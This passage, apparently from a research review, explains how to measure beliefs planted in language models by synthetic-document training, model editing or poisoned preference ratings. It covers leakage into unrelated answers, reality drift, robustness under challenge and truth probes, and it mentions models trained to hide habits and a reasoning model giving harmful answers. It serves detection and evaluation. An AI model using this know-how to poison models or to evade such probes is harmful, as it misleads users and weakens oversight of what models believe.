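This is a serious objection to any score that expects one answer where several would fit. A tester can still measure spread by comparing the planted model with a control to see which answers changed, whether or not they changed correctly. For the main portability score, the tester should count only questions that have the same answer in every plausible version of the story, and choose them before seeing any results.

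The remaining questions can test whether the model's answers are consistent with each other. The tester might ask where the Eiffel Tower stands, where it was built and whether it has ever been moved. The answers "Rome, Paris, yes" and "Rome, Rome, no" are each consistent, but "Rome, Paris, no" is contradictory. One would expect that contradiction from a model that has learned a new answer to the first question and kept its old answers to the other two.

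The tester can put the claim in the control model's prompt and ask the same questions, to allow for the model's own background beliefs. Cohen and colleagues similarly used prompts beginning "Imagine that". With LLaMA and popular subjects, logical generalization was 57.2 per cent, compared with 22.0 per cent with ROME. The prompted answers are useful for comparison, but they can't be assumed to be correct. When prompted LLaMA failed a RippleEdits question, it declined to answer 71 per cent of the time, and the word "imagine" may encourage storytelling.

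Ambiguous answer keys don't explain all the failures either. Hase and colleagues built a setting in which the right response to an edit is known exactly. They generated noisy sentences from Wikidata facts, trained a language model on them from scratch, and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data to calculate the probability that each related fact should have after an edit. The edited language models consistently assigned different probabilities to these related facts.

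## Testing whether unrelated answers stay the same

If a model believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it has a reason to say that people near the tower speak Italian, but no reason to say that the Louvre is in Rome too. *Leakage* is a change in answers that the planted belief gives the model no reason to change. To find it, a tester has to ask questions that seem unrelated to the claim.

### Choosing questions at different distances

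A locality score depends heavily on which questions the tester asks. If the planted belief has nothing to do with chemistry, a thousand chemistry questions would make almost any model look undamaged. It is better to sample questions at several distances from the planted claim and report a separate score for each distance.

| Distance from the claim | Example | Answer before tuning |
|---|---|---|
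| Another fact about the same subject | How tall is the Eiffel Tower? | About 330 metres |
| Same relation, similar subject | Which city is the Arc de Triomphe in? | Paris |
| Same topic | Who designed the Sagrada Família? | Antoni Gaudí |
| Random topic | What is the chemical symbol for potassium? | K |

The preservation and relation-specificity questions in RippleEdits all concern the edited subject, so they test only the shortest distance from the planted claim. Questions about similar subjects are probably more sensitive because their answers are more likely to depend on the same weights as the claim.

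Distance in meaning may not match distance inside the model. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, edited facts in a graph of 30,319 facts and measured the rise in *perplexity* (how unexpected a model finds a text) for other facts. They looked for nearby facts both by following links in the graph and by comparing *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent each fact. The table shows the rise in perplexity after 200 scattered edits with MEMIT.

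| Neighbours found by | One step away | Two steps away | Not connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links in the graph | 1.08 | 1.42 | 4.05 |
| Similar embeddings | 1.54 | 0.45 | 0.86 |

Facts with no link to the edits changed most, so a tester who followed the links would have missed the largest changes. Embeddings predicted the changes better here, but not with every editing method. After 200 scattered edits with ROME, perplexity rose by more than 340 at every distance on the similarity graph, and it rose most for unconnected facts. A sensible compromise is to choose most questions by meaning and add some whose embeddings lie close to the planted claim.

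### Agreement with the old model and agreement with the truth

For $N$ unrelated questions $x_i$, locality compares the answers $a$ before and after tuning:

$$\text{Locality} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[a_{\text{after}}(x_i) = a_{\text{before}}(x_i)\big]$$

The locality formula counts unchanged answers, whether or not they are correct. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 unrelated questions right before tuning. Afterwards, 5 of the right answers have become wrong, 5 wrong answers have become right, and 10 wrong answers have turned into different wrong answers. Accuracy is still 70 per cent, but locality is 80 per cent because 20 answers changed.

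Locality also falls when tuning corrects a mistake in an unrelated answer, so an improvement can look like damage. Tuning on ordinary ratings may correct some mistakes, so the tester should compare the locality of the model with the planted belief to that of the control.

Random sampling lowers the score too. If the untuned model answers "Paris" in 80 per cent of its replies and "Lyon" in the rest, two of its replies will agree only 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), so a model that tuning left unchanged would score 68 per cent on that question. Asking the untuned model every question twice and comparing the two sets of answers gives the highest score that a tuned model could reasonably reach.

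### Why a benchmark can miss the damage

A general benchmark score can hide changes concentrated in one topic. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and tuning makes 5 of those answers wrong. The score falls from 70.0 to 69.5 per cent, while the margin of error on each score is nearly 3 points. The fall is just as small if all 5 are among the benchmark's 10 questions about buildings in Paris, even though half the answers on that topic have changed. Most benchmarks would have fewer than ten such questions.

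Sutradhar and Roger trained copies of Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents, one copy for each of 25 false facts. The copies scored within noise of the original model on tests of general knowledge, graduate-level science and school mathematics, but they had become worse at telling real things from invented ones.

Averages can also hide changes caused by preference tuning. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on one goal, such as helpfulness, and then on another, such as harmlessness. They tracked both the averages and how strongly the model favoured the better answer in each pair from the earlier goal. This preference weakened for some pairs and strengthened for others, and which pairs moved in each direction varied with the data and the order of training.

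Bhandari and colleagues also measured the angle between the gradients for the two goals and found them close to perpendicular. By the one-step formula, an inner product near zero means no change, but they computed it for a whole batch, so pairs that the training pushed up could have cancelled out pairs that it pushed down. They suggest indirect drift, and they measured gradients only for the small added LoRA matrices that they trained. Whatever the explanation, finding that the average gradients are nearly perpendicular does not replace asking the model the unrelated questions.

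### The planted claim in unrelated replies

The spread of a planted claim is easiest to notice when the model keeps bringing the claim up in unrelated answers. Slocum and colleagues planted the false claim that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had strong trial results and the unanimous backing of an expert committee. When they asked the model what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy, it offered Relyvrio as an example.

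They used three sets of prompts. The first was close to the subject (how regulators assess drugs for rare neurological diseases), and the second was only distantly related, like the careers question. The third was unrelated but contained words that might prompt the model to mention the drug or the vote, such as a request for help with a novel featuring committee votes. A reply counted if it mentioned either one, even if it gave the true account. The test therefore measures *salience*, or how readily a model brings up a subject, not whether it believes the claim.

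When a model with a planted belief was told that it had recently been trained on something false and asked what that was, it sometimes named the subject of the planted belief. It did so about as often when told that the information was true. Slocum and colleagues conclude that the model named the subject because it was prominent, not because the model had detected a falsehood.

Mixing in an equal number of ordinary web pages reduced salience, as did putting a fixed tag before each synthetic document without training the model to produce the tag. The model then learned to raise the subject mainly after the tag. In a small Qwen 3 model, a penalty for drifting from the original model on ordinary text also reduced salience, but only at a very high setting, and less than the tag did. Cutting the number of documents from 40,000 to 8,000 reduced salience strongly but also weakened the belief.

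Without these measures, traces of the planted fact appeared even when a model processed unrelated text. Slocum and colleagues averaged the difference in internal activations between the original and the trained model over 2,000 web texts. When they translated this difference into tokens, many of the top 20 were related to the planted fact.

To run the behavioural test on a fact planted through ratings, a tester can count how often the planted model, the control and the model before tuning mention it in unrelated answers. Mentions seem likely to be rare in the main ratings-only experiment of Hilel and colleagues. The made-up animal, the wag, didn't appear there even in free answers to questions about it, and the many ordinary ratings may have diluted the claim as web pages do. The model trained with direct access to the data would be a harder test because it did describe wags in free answers,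 but no one has reported how often it mentions them in conversations about something else.

### Words that turn up in the wrong place

A model can also reuse a word from the planted text in unrelated answers without repeating the claim it came from. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) call this *priming*. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, they trained models on a text that associates joy with the colour vermilion. The models then gave vermilion as a possible colour of polluted water, sand and human skin.

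Their dataset has 1,320 short texts, each built around one of 12 keywords for a colour, place, job or food. The texts range from plain facts to scrambled words. In the main experiments, one text took the place of one training example in each of 20 to 40 consecutive batches, and a separate model learned each text. The priming score for a keyword $k$ is an average over unrelated openings $x_j$ on the same theme, such as "The color of sand typically is":

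$$S_{\text{prime}} = \mathbb{E}_{j}\left[\frac{P_{\text{after}}(k \mid x_j)}{P_{\text{before}}(k \mid x_j)}\right]$$

A ratio is sensitive, but it can mislead when the starting probability is very small. If the probability of "Rome" rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 after one opening and from 0.2 to 0.4 after another, the ratios are 100 and 2, and the score, which is their average, is 51. Nearly all of that score comes from the first opening, after which users would still almost never see "Rome". The tester should therefore report the probabilities along with the ratios.

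The best predictor of priming was the keyword's probability in its text before training. Priming occurred when that probability was below about one in a thousand, and there was very little above that threshold. This held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. The pattern appeared after just three presentations of a text, spaced 20 batches apart. Priming was much weaker across themes, so a colour seldom turned up in answers about jobs. This is another reason to sample questions at several distances.

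Sun and colleagues then tested whether surprise was a cause of priming. They rewrote the 48 texts that primed most so that intermediate phrases led up to the keyword, which made it less surprising. The median priming score in PaLM 2 fell by 75 per cent, and the model still learned the original text. Discarding the largest 8 per cent of weight updates cut priming by a median of 96 per cent in PaLM 2, again without stopping the model from learning the text, though they don't know why this works.

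If the threshold also applies to training on ratings, priming would be less likely in some attacks. Hilel and colleagues' coin-flip prompts already contained the false statement, so its words were likely when the model produced them. In the invented Eiffel Tower example, "Rome" starts at a probability of 0.01, ten times the threshold of 0.001. But the threshold may not apply, because Sun and colleagues trained models to predict the next word, while preference tuning makes whole preferred answers more likely and whole rejected answers less likely. A tester could check for priming by measuring the probability of "Rome" after openings such as "The conference will take place in the city of" in both the planted model and the control.

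### Drift in neighbouring beliefs

Smaller changes may not show up in the model's replies. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* looks for them with probes, which score each statement for truth. Its author trained Llama 3 models of two sizes on synthetic documents for three false claims: wrong baking advice, a new dwarf planet, and mathematics whose results depend on where you are. Each claim was tested with 20 downstream statements that the claim should make more likely, 20 negations of those statements, and 20 unrelated controls. The table gives the average change in the probe's score, which runs from 0 to 1.

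| Claim and model size | Planted claim | Downstream | Negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baking, 3 billion | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| Baking, 8 billion | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Planet, 3 billion | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| Planet, 8 billion | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Mathematics, 3 billion | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| Mathematics, 8 billion | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

The planted claims spread to more of their consequences in the smaller model, but its scores for unrelated statements also changed. The larger model's scores for unrelated statements changed less, but it often failed to update related ones. Wide spread to consequences and leakage into unrelated statements may therefore occur together, so a tester who measures only one could easily misjudge the model.

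Some of the changes are logically inconsistent. If a statement becomes less likely, its negation should become more likely, but in the larger model the scores for the planet claim and its negation both fell. Their average scores added up to 0.97 before training and 0.88 after, when they should add up to 1. Probe scores are not true probabilities, so the exact sums mean little, but the check is easy to run and doesn't require knowing which statements are true.

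Training on false claims also narrowed the gap between the average scores of plain truths ("The Great Wall of China is in China") and plain falsehoods. In the larger model, the gap fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on travel-booking dialogues or ordinary assistant conversations left it unchanged, which the author takes as evidence that false content is to blame. That is doubtful, because training on mathematics problems, which contained no planted falsehood, also cut the gap to 0.75. Unfamiliar material may be enough to narrow it.

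In the study, scores near 0 or 1 also moved more than those in the middle. This could partly be an artefact, since a score near 0 has little room to fall and noisy extreme scores tend to be less extreme when measured again. The controls showed no such trend, which counts against that explanation, though the groups were small.

Training on preference ratings could cause similar drift in unrelated answers even if the planted belief were true. Probing unrelated statements in both the model with the planted belief and a model given matched true facts would show whether the belief's falsehood causes the drift.

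### Telling real things from invented ones

A model that learns about one invented thing may become readier to believe in others. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, call this *reality drift*. They ask a model to complete sentences such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and compute $p(e)$, the probability of "real" as a share of the two options, averaged over several wordings. For a set $R$ of real things and a set $F$ of fictional or made-up ones that the training never mentioned, the separation is

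$$\text{Separation} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{e \in R} p(e) \;-\; \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{e \in F} p(e)$$

A perfect score is 1, or 100 points. The researchers trained models on synthetic documents describing four hidden habits, such as promoting animal welfare. The table compares the untouched chat models with models trained directly on these documents and with "grafted" models. To make a grafted model, they trained the earlier version that had not yet been trained to chat, and added the resulting weight changes to the finished chat model. Capability is an average over general benchmarks and tests of software tool use.

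| Model | Capability | Real minus made-up | Real minus famous fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, untouched | 80.7 | 87.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained directly | 75.1 | 31.4 | 38.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, grafted | 77.6 | 69.7 | 63.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, untouched | 78.6 | 78.0 | 86.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trained directly | 72.7 | 22.6 | 50.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, grafted | 72.8 | 66.1 | 81.2 |

Direct training lowered capability by about 6 points and separation from made-up things by more than 55 points. On average, the directly trained Qwen model gave Harry Potter a 55 per cent chance of being real, up from 1 per cent. The grafted and directly trained Llama models have the same capability score, so nobody could have told them apart by their benchmark results.

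A belief can be planted with little reality drift. In another experiment, Nutter and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on the documents first and taught it to follow instructions afterwards. It accepted what the documents had invented, but its belief in other made-up things was only 5 points above the control's. When they planted five false facts instead of hidden habits, direct training reduced the separation much less, from 87.3 to 67.4. One possible reason is that documents about a model's supposed habits invent many companies and products and treat them all as real.

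The training tag helped here too. It cut the directly trained model's belief in made-up things from 58.8 to 27.7 per cent, but the model also showed the intended habits less.

The study's only preference tuning was a KTO stage, run after the models were trained on the documents and meant to teach them to hide their habits. In the grafted Qwen models, a probe separated real from made-up things by 18.6 points before this stage and 21.6 after, compared with 30.0 in the untouched model, so KTO did not undo the damage from the documents. The stage also wasn't used to plant a claim, so these results don't test whether planting one with KTO would cause drift.

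Ratings might do similar harm to documents because they act on a finished chat model, which is where documents did most harm. But they might do less because they use the chat format that the model already knows, and Nutter and colleagues suspect that the harm comes from documents interfering with what the model learned in post-training. The made-up "wag" would be a good test because it teaches the model that an invented animal is real. The tester could ask about obscure real animals such as the okapi, famous fictional ones such as the Jabberwock, and names invented for the test. It's best to report the average for each group, since separation falls both when a model believes in invented animals and when it begins to doubt real ones.

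### Subjects with similar names

New facts do the most damage to known facts about subjects that the model represents similarly. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions and answers, half about facts it knew and half about facts it didn't. As the model learned the new facts, its accuracy on other facts it already knew dropped by about 15 points from its peak. The drop disappeared when the training data contained only known facts, so the new facts had caused it.

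They then taught the model 10,000 made-up places, each assigned to a real country. Some names mixed pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random codes, and two more groups fell between these extremes. Before training, the researchers measured how similar the model's internal representation of each group was to its representation of real cities, on a scale where 1 means the two point in the same direction.

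| Made-up place names | Similarity to real cities | Loss of accuracy on known facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two pieces replaced by code | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One piece replaced by code | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Mixed from real names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

With a million made-up places, the loss reached 39 points for the realistic names and stayed at 4 points or below for the codes. The model learned the new facts completely in both cases, so a lack of capacity is unlikely to explain the loss.

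Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of memory. Each subject has an internal vector $k$, and each answer has an output direction $u$. Learning that subject $j$ has answer $a$ changes the score of answer $y$ for another subject $h$ by

$$\delta_y = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar{u}\rangle\,\langle k_j,\, k_h\rangle$$

Here $\bar{u}$ is the average output direction, weighted by the model's current predictions. The last factor, the overlap between the two subjects, determines which other facts the change affects. Whether an answer then flips also depends on how far ahead the old answer was, since an answer with a large lead can lose a lot of probability and still be the most likely.

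Under DPO with one-word answers, the same simplified memory gives a similar result. The average $\bar{u}$ appears in both gradients and cancels, leaving

$$\delta_y = \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\langle u_y,\; u_w - u_l\rangle\,\langle k_j,\, k_h\rangle$$

where $u_w$ and $u_l$ are the directions for the preferred and rejected answers. Training on the Eiffel Tower would push every similar subject towards "Rome" and away from "Paris", and the landmarks most like it are often in Paris. The push may also last longer. Once "Rome" has reached 0.99 and "Paris" has fallen to 0.01, the push in supervised fine-tuning is down to about a hundredth of its initial size. The DPO factor $\sigma(-m)$, with $\beta$ at 0.1, has only gone from 0.5 to 0.29. This is a prediction from a toy model, and one planted claim should do far less damage overall than 10,000, but it shows where to look.

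For the made-up animal, the tester could ask what a wagtail is (a small bird) and where wagyu beef comes from (Japan). For the tower, the tester could ask where the Eifel hills are (Germany). Spelling is only a rough guide, so it helps to rank candidates by how similar their representations in the untuned model are to that of the planted belief's subject.

Kaplan and colleagues cut the loss on known facts from 15 points to about 2 with self-distillation, which penalises the model for departing from the predictions of a frozen earlier copy. That penalty covers every possible next token, whereas DPO compares the model with its reference only on the two given answers. DPO's reference model may therefore protect neighbouring facts much less.

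### Whether a model's own answers disturb less

Users rate answers that the chatbot wrote, and several studies suggest that training on a model's own output does less harm. Training is *on-policy* when the model learns from answers it has just produced, and *off-policy* when the answers come from a fixed collection or another model. According to *RL's Razor* (2025), how much a model forgets depends on how far it drifts from its starting point on the new task, measured by KL divergence. On science questions, models trained with on-policy methods drifted less for the same gain than those trained with supervised fine-tuning or SimPO, an offline preference method. One on-policy method used only correct answers, so the benefit did not depend on showing the model bad ones.

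*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also finds less forgetting with on-policy data, but the correlation between drift and lost performance was only 0.52, so drift accounts for about a quarter of the variation. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), supervised fine-tuning on answers from a teacher version of the same model led to more forgetting than on-policy training did.

These comparisons often change the loss and the source of the answers at the same time. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, separated the two by training small models to imitate larger ones, using either the small model's own answers or the larger model's. The source of the answers made little difference to forgetting, but the learning rate had a larger effect. The average over seven unrelated benchmarks moved by at most 1.3 points at the lower of two learning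 rates, and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at five times that rate. This evidence is better controlled than the other comparisons, but it concerns imitation of a larger model, and the small models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

Training on stored user ratings falls somewhere in between. The chatbot wrote the rated answers, but DPO and KTO normally reuse a fixed collection while the model changes, so the answers become less typical of it. SimPO also uses a fixed collection, and it was among the methods that drifted more. Training on ratings may therefore cause more than a little drift, even though the model wrote the answers.

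All four studies also measured forgetting mainly on broad benchmarks, which could miss changes in answers to questions close to the planted claim. A direct test would plant the same claim with the chatbot's own answers and with answers from another model, each at two learning rates. All four runs would stop at the same edit success, and the tester would then compare locality at each distance from the claim. Without matched learning rates, the result could be misleading. Hilel and colleagues used learning rates that differed by a factor of five between tests, and the same ratio separated mild from severe forgetting in the work of Piskorz and colleagues.

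## Testing whether the model acts on the belief and defends it

A model may answer "Rome" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is, but leave the tower out of a Rome sightseeing plan and withdraw the claim as soon as a user objects. If believing a claim means behaving as though it were true, this model doesn't believe what it repeats. Slocum and colleagues measure belief depth in three ways: whether the model uses a claim in tasks that don't ask about it (generality), whether it maintains the claim when challenged (robustness), and whether the claim produces activations like those produced by facts the model knows (internal representation). They didn't plant claims through ratings, but a tester could run the same tests on a model that learned a claim that way.

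### The claims and how they were planted

Slocum and colleagues planted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They sorted the claims into four groups by plausibility.

| Group | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Blatantly false | 9 | Professional bakers heat the oven to 450°F for cakes (the usual temperature is 350°F) |
| Subtly false | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
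| False events before the training data ended | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in August 2022 (they voted not to) |
| False events after the training data ended | 5 | The US government dropped its April 2025 tariff plan within days |

The groups are a rough guide to difficulty. The cake claim, for example, is in the same group as the claim that some honeybees break the sound barrier. The probability that the untuned model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions was a better guide, explaining nearly 60 per cent of the variation between claims on most tests. A tester can measure this probability before collecting any ratings, to see which claims the model is likely to adopt. Asking the model to rate each claim's plausibility worked less well.

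The researchers compared AlphaEdit and SDF with a persuasive prompt, the most effective of 20 versions written by another model. AlphaEdit links one subject to one object at a time, so they had to break each claim's long description into single sentences. Many of those sentences were still too complex for the method, which may explain part of its poor results. Adding rewordings of each sentence did not reliably help.

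### Tasks that don't ask about the claim

The generality tests are practical tasks, causal questions and Fermi estimates (rough calculations of an unknown quantity from several guessed ones). For the cake claim, one practical task was to write code for a smart oven, and one causal question was about temperature-related safety rules in commercial bakeries. One Fermi estimate was of bakeries' maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last and so on how hot they run.

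For the Eiffel Tower, the practical task could be to plan three days of sightseeing in Rome. A causal question could be which city's hotels would lose the most business if the tower closed for a year. If the model believes the tower is in Rome, its estimate of how many tickets Rome's monuments sell each year should include the millions of people who go up the tower.

After SDF or a persuasive prompt, models generally used the false claim in all three forms, although less often in practical tasks when the claim was blatantly false. After AlphaEdit, they mostly did not use it. Some SDF beliefs also affected answers on distant topics. For example, a model that had learned a false law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. SDF models gave the planted answers as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English, although all their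 training documents were in English.

A task can accidentally reveal the planted claim. One such claim was that traders unconsciously favour prices set by Fibonacci ratios. The matching task was to improve a trading program, but it mentioned that traders seem to cluster their orders around certain percentage levels. A model with no planted belief could have followed that hint, so the judge had instructions to count only specific details that the task did not supply. The SDF model's reply passed because it cited the invented researcher from the training documents. Giving the same task to a control model would show the effect of the hint alone.

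The judge's rules also differ between tests. On causal questions, the judge normally counts a reply that never touches on the claim as agreeing with the truth. On practical tasks, it counts a generic reply as ambiguous, and the researchers exclude it, which raises the score. A lower score on causal questions than on practical tasks therefore doesn't by itself show that the belief is weaker there.

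### Warnings, criticism and debate

To test robustness, Slocum and colleagues first asked open questions about the claim in a neutral setting. They then repeated the questions under three kinds of pressure:

- A warning told the model that it had just been trained on something false, and that it should answer from common sense and first principles.
- A request for criticism showed the model a text that agreed with the claim and asked what was false in it.
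- A debate gave another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, four turns to point out contradictions and argue that the claim was wrong.

The warning lowered belief only slightly in SDF models but substantially in prompted ones. In the published Kansas example, the prompted model and the AlphaEdit model both answered correctly that voters had defeated the amendment. The SDF model repeated that the amendment had passed by 52 to 48 per cent. When it was asked to criticise a text containing the false result, its criticism addressed a detail about a related abortion ban and did not challenge the result.

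Models also mostly kept their SDF beliefs in the debates, and some tried to persuade their opponent with supporting details from the training documents. But the debates may have been an easy test. In the Kansas debate, the opponent argued that a margin that narrow could not have had such large legal effects, but never mentioned that the amendment had failed. A narrow majority can change a constitution, so the model had little reason to change its position.

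Belief in blatantly false claims was much more fragile. SDF models often recognised these claims as false when asked to criticise a text, and did so more readily when told that a different model had written it. In a harder test, the researchers showed models a full true account and a full false one and asked which was more likely. Neither SDF nor prompting made models choose the blatantly false accounts at a high rate.

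SDF models gave the planted answer much less often when they met stronger evidence, a detailed true account returned by a simulated web search. For most kinds of claim, the original model abandoned the truth at a similar rate when the search returned the false account. Models accept search results whichever side they support, so the drop alone doesn't show that the planted belief is shallow. A tester who challenges a planted belief should therefore challenge a matched true fact in the same way. If the model gives up both equally often, the test has measured how easily the model changes its answer rather than how deeply it holds the false claim.

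### Models that only play along

A model can also act on a claim because the prompt seems to invite role-play. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a forum post, tested this with the false claim that honey spoils. When a prompt told Llama 3.3 70B to pretend the claim was true, the model scored 100 per cent on all four measures of belief used in earlier work on SDF, and close to 100 per cent with two extra challenges. A model trained on 10,000 documents about honey scored lower on every measure.

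Slocum and colleagues also tried instructing a model to pretend. The model did well on direct questions, but its score dropped when they told it to examine its own reasoning. The two results came from different claims and wordings, so a warning exposes some kinds of role-play but can't be relied on to expose all of them.

The post proposes testing the model in situations where the false claim would get someone hurt. Chat models are trained to avoid harm, so a model that is only pretending to believe the claim should drop it. The first attempt used the claim that bleach is a good sports drink, but was inconclusive because the fine-tuned model had barely learned it. In a similar test by Slocum and colleagues, the pretending model gave the false answer much less often than the SDF model did, for subtle claims and for events before the training data ended. To test the Eiffel Tower claim, a user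 in Paris could ask for the quickest way to reach a relative who has collapsed at the tower.

Even this test can fail, because a model's habit of refusing to cause harm also depends on context. The post describes the reasoning model R1 giving harmful answers while noting in its reasoning that the situation was fictional.

### More time to reason

Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model detects a planted false belief when it reasons for longer. They used six planted claims and Qwen3-32B, which reasons in writing before it answers. They asked it to reason in up to 30 steps, to analyze more deeply, or to think aloud for between five seconds and a full working day. They also forced the reasoning to an exact length. In every case, they told the model to look for contradictions with its other knowledge.

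None of these methods consistently lowered belief. In one reply about cakes, the model mentioned that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F. It switched from one answer to the other during its reasoning in no more than about 10 per cent of cases, in either direction. The researchers suggest that current training gives models no incentive to question their existing beliefs.

They stopped at 1,200 tokens because beyond that the model only repeated itself. The result may not hold for models that can use much longer reasoning productively. But it shows that a confident answer after long reasoning is weak evidence that a claim is true, since the reasoning can start from the planted claim.

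### Reading truth from activations

From the list $h$ of activations at the end of a statement, a truth probe computes a score for the statement's truth:

$$P(\text{true} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the number $b$. Slocum and colleagues trained their standard probes on 200 true and false statements about unrelated subjects, such as whether a named airline is a company. They then applied the probes to pairs of statements, one with the planted claim and one with the truth. A pair counted as evidence of belief only if the probe marked the planted claim as true and the truth as false. A probe that guessed at random on each statement would reach 25 per cent, so a rate near that level may only mean that the probe doesn't work on the subject.

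SDF passed this test on most claims, though not the most blatant ones, and so did prompting. A prompted model abandons the claim under a mild challenge, so the standard probe may be detecting what the current text treats as true rather than what the model would conclude without that text. Adding the warning about false training lowered the probe's belief rate more for prompted models than for SDF models. A tester can therefore learn more by running the probe with and without the warning.

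Slocum and colleagues also trained stricter *adversarial* probes, whose training data included planted claims labelled by whether they were true. They used the 20 false and 20 true facts planted in Llama 3.1 8B, plus 20 subjects with nothing planted. Each probe was trained on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested on the remaining one, so it could succeed only by using a sign of falsehood that carried over to a new subject. The probes identified most of the planted false facts as false, but missed all the false events set after the model's training data ended and three of the five set before it.

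A failure of this kind means that no single linear direction separated the claim from the truth. The model could still store the two differently, in a more complex pattern.

### Disbelief or a trace of training?

It is also ambiguous when a probe succeeds in picking out a planted claim. The probe may be detecting the model's disbelief or only a trace of unusual training, which is why the researchers included the planted true facts.

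Slocum and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to see what one adversarial probe relied on. This tool splits activations into many features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of text. Some of the probe's features responded to conspiracy theories or false statements about geography, as one would expect if it were detecting disbelief. Others responded to hypothetical situations, or to words for what is normal and conventional. The synthetic documents used words of surprise far more often than ordinary web pages did, so the probe may have partly recognised their style.

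The set-up probably made such traces stronger, because the researchers saved computing power by leaving out the ordinary web pages they mixed into their main SDF training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that unrelated text weakens such traces.

When a belief is planted through ratings, a probe could be detecting a trace of the training, such as the tone or length of the answers that raters approved, instead of disbelief. A tester can check for this with a matched true claim trained in the same way. If the probe flags both claims, it has probably found a trace of training. If it flags only the false one, disbelief is more likely. The tester can also retrain the model with more ordinary ratings mixed in. If the probe then separates the planted claim less well but the model's behaviour stays the same, the probe was relying on a trace.

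Probes can also overstate belief. In *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, training also shifted the smaller model's probe scores for unrelated statements. A higher score for the planted claim is therefore evidence of belief only if the increase is larger than this general shift.

### Looking for words that the model doesn't write

Sutradhar and Roger look for disbelief without training a probe on true and false statements. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, with each document's fact placed before it in a special tag, so that the model would learn to absorb facts from its prompt. They then tested it with new facts in the tag. Their belief rate is the share of replies that act on the fact without naming the prompt as its source. On simple questions, this rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on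 10,000. Between 100 and 10,000 facts, each tenfold increase added about 0.1.

The model resisted challenges less well than models trained by SDF on a single fact in two tests. In one, questions assumed the real facts. For example, when the tag stated that New York is in the Himalayas and is Canada's capital, one question mentioned the city's position on the Atlantic coast and asked for ferry routes. In the other, a user twice told the model that reliable sources contradicted it. This push-back test counts a conversation only if the model asserts the fact at the start and still does after both objections, so a low score can mean that the model dropped the claim or that it never made it. A tester should report separately how often the model makes the claim and how often it then keeps it. If a model makes the claim in 80 of 100 conversations and keeps it in 20, it has kept the claim in a quarter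 of the conversations where it made it.

To look inside the model, they used the Jacobian lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced in July 2026. At each token, a language model keeps a list of numbers that every layer updates, and the final version determines the next token. The lens estimates which words an intermediate version makes the model more likely to say, now or later. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list after layer $\ell$ at token $t$, and $z_s$ is the final list at token $s$, the lens first computes

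$$J_\ell = \operatorname{mean}_{s \ge t}\left(\frac{\partial z_s}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right)$$

The derivative measures how much a small change at layer $\ell$ changes the final list at the same token or a later one. The mean covers many texts as well as many tokens, which removes effects that are specific to one context. The lens then converts the result into a score for every word in the vocabulary:

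$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix the model uses to turn its final list into token scores, norm rescales the list, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the ten highest-ranked tokens were words such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. The table gives the average count in the middle layers just after the model has read the fact.

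| Model | Fact in the prompt | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| SDF on one false fact | That fact | 0.006 |
| SDF on one false fact | A different false fact | 0.324 |
| Trained to absorb tagged facts | False | 0.013 |
| Trained to absorb tagged facts | True | 0.010 |

The original model produced about one falsity word for every two readings of a false fact. The model trained on tagged facts produced almost none, much like the SDF model reading the fact it had learned. Lenses fitted to each trained model gave the same result as the original model's lens, which suggests that the original lens was not missing the signal because training had changed the activations.

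Training also made the models less likely to flag falsehoods in general. For ordinary false statements in the prompt without the tag, the count fell from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones. Inside the tag it fell to 0.01 or less, so the tag had a further effect. A low count for a planted belief may only mean that the model flags fewer falsehoods of any kind, so tests with the lens should also include unrelated falsehoods.

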